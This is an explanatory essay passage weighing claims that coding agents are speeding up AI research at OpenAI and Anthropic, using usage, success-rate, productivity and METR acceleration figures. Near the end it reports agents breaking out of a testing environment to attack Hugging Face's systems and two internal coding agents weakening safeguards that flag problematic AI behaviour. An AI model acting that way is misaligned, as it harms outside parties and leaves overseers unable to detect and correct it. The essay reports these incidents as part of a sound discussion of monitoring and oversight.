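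The figure is also an average, which a few heavy users can raise a lot. If nine researchers each ran one agent-workday and a tenth ran 22, the average would be 3.1. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that use is this uneven. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day in mid-August, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

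Even if agents did three days' worth of useful work, research would not necessarily go three times as fast. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a project and agents make that part ten times faster. The whole project then takes 64% as long as before, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI likewise warned that progress probably wouldn't keep up with its usage figures and that the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

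Usage has kept climbing. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a new average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, up 62% from September. Emberson fitted a trend to the spending data to get the growth rate in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

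Higher prices may explain part of that growth. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending rose steeply in late July and guessed that this was when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in November that a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave can both raise the dollar figure. Spending could therefore rise even if researchers delegated no more work.

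### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are a better test of Chen's claims than running time. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' agent sessions would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. According to EconoTimes, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

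Agents did much better at some kinds of work than others. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users).

This difference makes the rise to 46% hard to interpret. Suppose the agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the delegated work to half, the overall success rate would still rise from about 30% to 52%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, and that the figures therefore do not isolate a change in the agents' abilities.

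The figures could also understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, and the tasks within each time band may also have become harder. Both success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, and only a large change in the mix of tasks could produce that without any improvement in the models. Some of the rise is probably real, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

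Another problem is that OpenAI's September analysis left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. An agent that repairs a broken training run leaves clear evidence of success, but one that suggests a promising research direction may not. The success rates are therefore probably least informative about the open-ended work that Chen most wants to automate.

OpenAI based its September announcement of an automated research intern on its own measurements. Its definition includes some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, all under human direction, but sets no success rate. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the definition, but it shows less independence than the word "automated" suggests.

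OpenAI's staff find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, which would make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. That is a little below the range Chen gave Haas. The question was hypothetical, however.

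### More code, but how much more software?

Chen also told Haas that people would be able to ship an app without learning to code. An OpenAI team tested part of this between August 2025 and February 2026 by building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. The product came to about a million lines of code and had hundreds of users inside OpenAI. The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

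The estimate isn't based on a direct comparison, because nobody also built the product without agents. A team writing by hand would have written less code. Lopopolo's team sometimes had Codex write its own version of a function that already existed in a public library, so that the agent could easily inspect and change it. Programmers usually avoid such work. Even if the project saved nine-tenths of the time needed to type and test a million lines by hand, it saved a smaller share of the time needed to build an equivalent product by hand.

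The engineers were busy even though they wrote no code. Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. The engineers broke large goals into small ones, let the agent operate the running app and read its logs, and set strict rules for which parts of the program could depend on which others. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their standards into the project and had background agents check for violations. This work takes a lot of engineering knowledge, so the project supports Chen's forecast about writing code much better than it supports the idea that someone who knows nothing about software could do the same.

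People could review the pull requests but didn't have to, because agents did most of the reviewing. In 2021 Chen and colleagues had concluded that people needed to check what the model wrote. Lopopolo would presumably reply that corrections take little effort when agents work so fast, and he makes that argument against waiting for approval before merging. But he limits it to projects with a similar set-up, and says that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

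Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, studied OpenAI's engineers through the pull requests of 41 core contributors to Codex's public code. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the median estimates for each contributor and day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of working days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

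The earlier figure rests on only 101 days, about two of them above the line, so the later quarters are more informative. The share was around 1% in the second half of 2025, then jumped to 5% in the first quarter of 2026. This fits Chen's remark that people woke up at the start of 2026 to find agents working in their profession, at least for a group of engineers who were building the agent themselves.

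Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. The three models' estimates also varied widely, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the median pull request.

Evidence from outside OpenAI bears more directly on the claim that professionals will become two or three times as productive. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang estimated how AI affects different stages of software production. According to *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), a blog post that discusses their study, AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases on GitHub. The increase is therefore well beyond Chen's two to three times if productivity means lines of code, but much smaller if it means finished software.

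The best defence of Chen's claims is that a release can contain more than it used to, and that companies need time to reorganise their reviewing and testing. Lopopolo's team did reorganise, and reported a very large gain. Still, a reader of the 2021 Codex paper would have expected the gap between code and releases.

### Can agents do the research?

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher requires agents that can find new ideas as well as carry out tasks. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI interviewed its own researchers, who credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining (initial training on a large body of data) of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last, though others still complained about the agents' research judgement. These are employees' recollections,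 and "helped generate" could mean anything from a decisive idea to a useful suggestion, but they fit Chen's June forecast that models would soon supply more of the innovations.

People still do most of the planning. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. Agents were better established as technical help. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This is good support for Chen's argument that much AI research is really engineering, because fixing a failed experiment within minutes can save a researcher an afternoon of work even if the agent contributes no ideas.

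Checking is likely to take up some of the time saved. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and computers can check many of the formal versions, but confirming that a new training method works better may take an expensive experiment.

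Outside AI labs, there was little sign of a surge in research by mid-2026. *Where is the acceleration of science?* cites an analysis by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham that found no explosion of new economics papers on the sites where researchers post them. Papers take a long time to write, so the effect may not be visible yet.

### Is AI research already moving faster?

The most thorough outside assessment concerns OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

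Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but it ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

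Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has a good reason to buy more of it. One model that Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. The pace doubles only if the company also doubles its computing power for research. A defender of METR's estimate could reply that AI deserves some credit for the extra computing power if the company bought it because AI had given its researchers more experiments worth running. The objection still matters for forecasts, because a lab that cannot keep buying computing power at the same rate would gain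 less from better agents. OpenAI has reported growth in both at once.

Other readers found METR's result more striking. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the result was consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation.

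In a later METR study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. As a result, outsiders may depend more on what the companies choose to publish.

### Support for the forecast, worry about the goal

These commentators were responding to the measurements by OpenAI and METR, not to Chen's interviews. Willison found OpenAI's account familiar, writing that agentic engineering took off there in 2026, as it had for pretty much everyone else. Mowshowitz also accepts that AI research is speeding up, but he fears it could be catastrophic and wants the labs to stop. Someone can therefore agree with nearly everything Chen expects agents to do and still oppose OpenAI's plan to build them.

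In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In October, EconoTimes reports, the company disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Such tampering is a risk when agents can change a company's code for hours without supervision.

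Jakub Pachocki, who makes many of OpenAI's research decisions with Chen, argued in an essay in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, which is not quite right because a lab could use today's models for defence while it delays the next ones. But Pachocki's essay leaves open how a lab should choose when the two aims conflict. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. If he is right, when an automated researcher arrives will depend on how well people can supervise the agents as well as on how capable they become.
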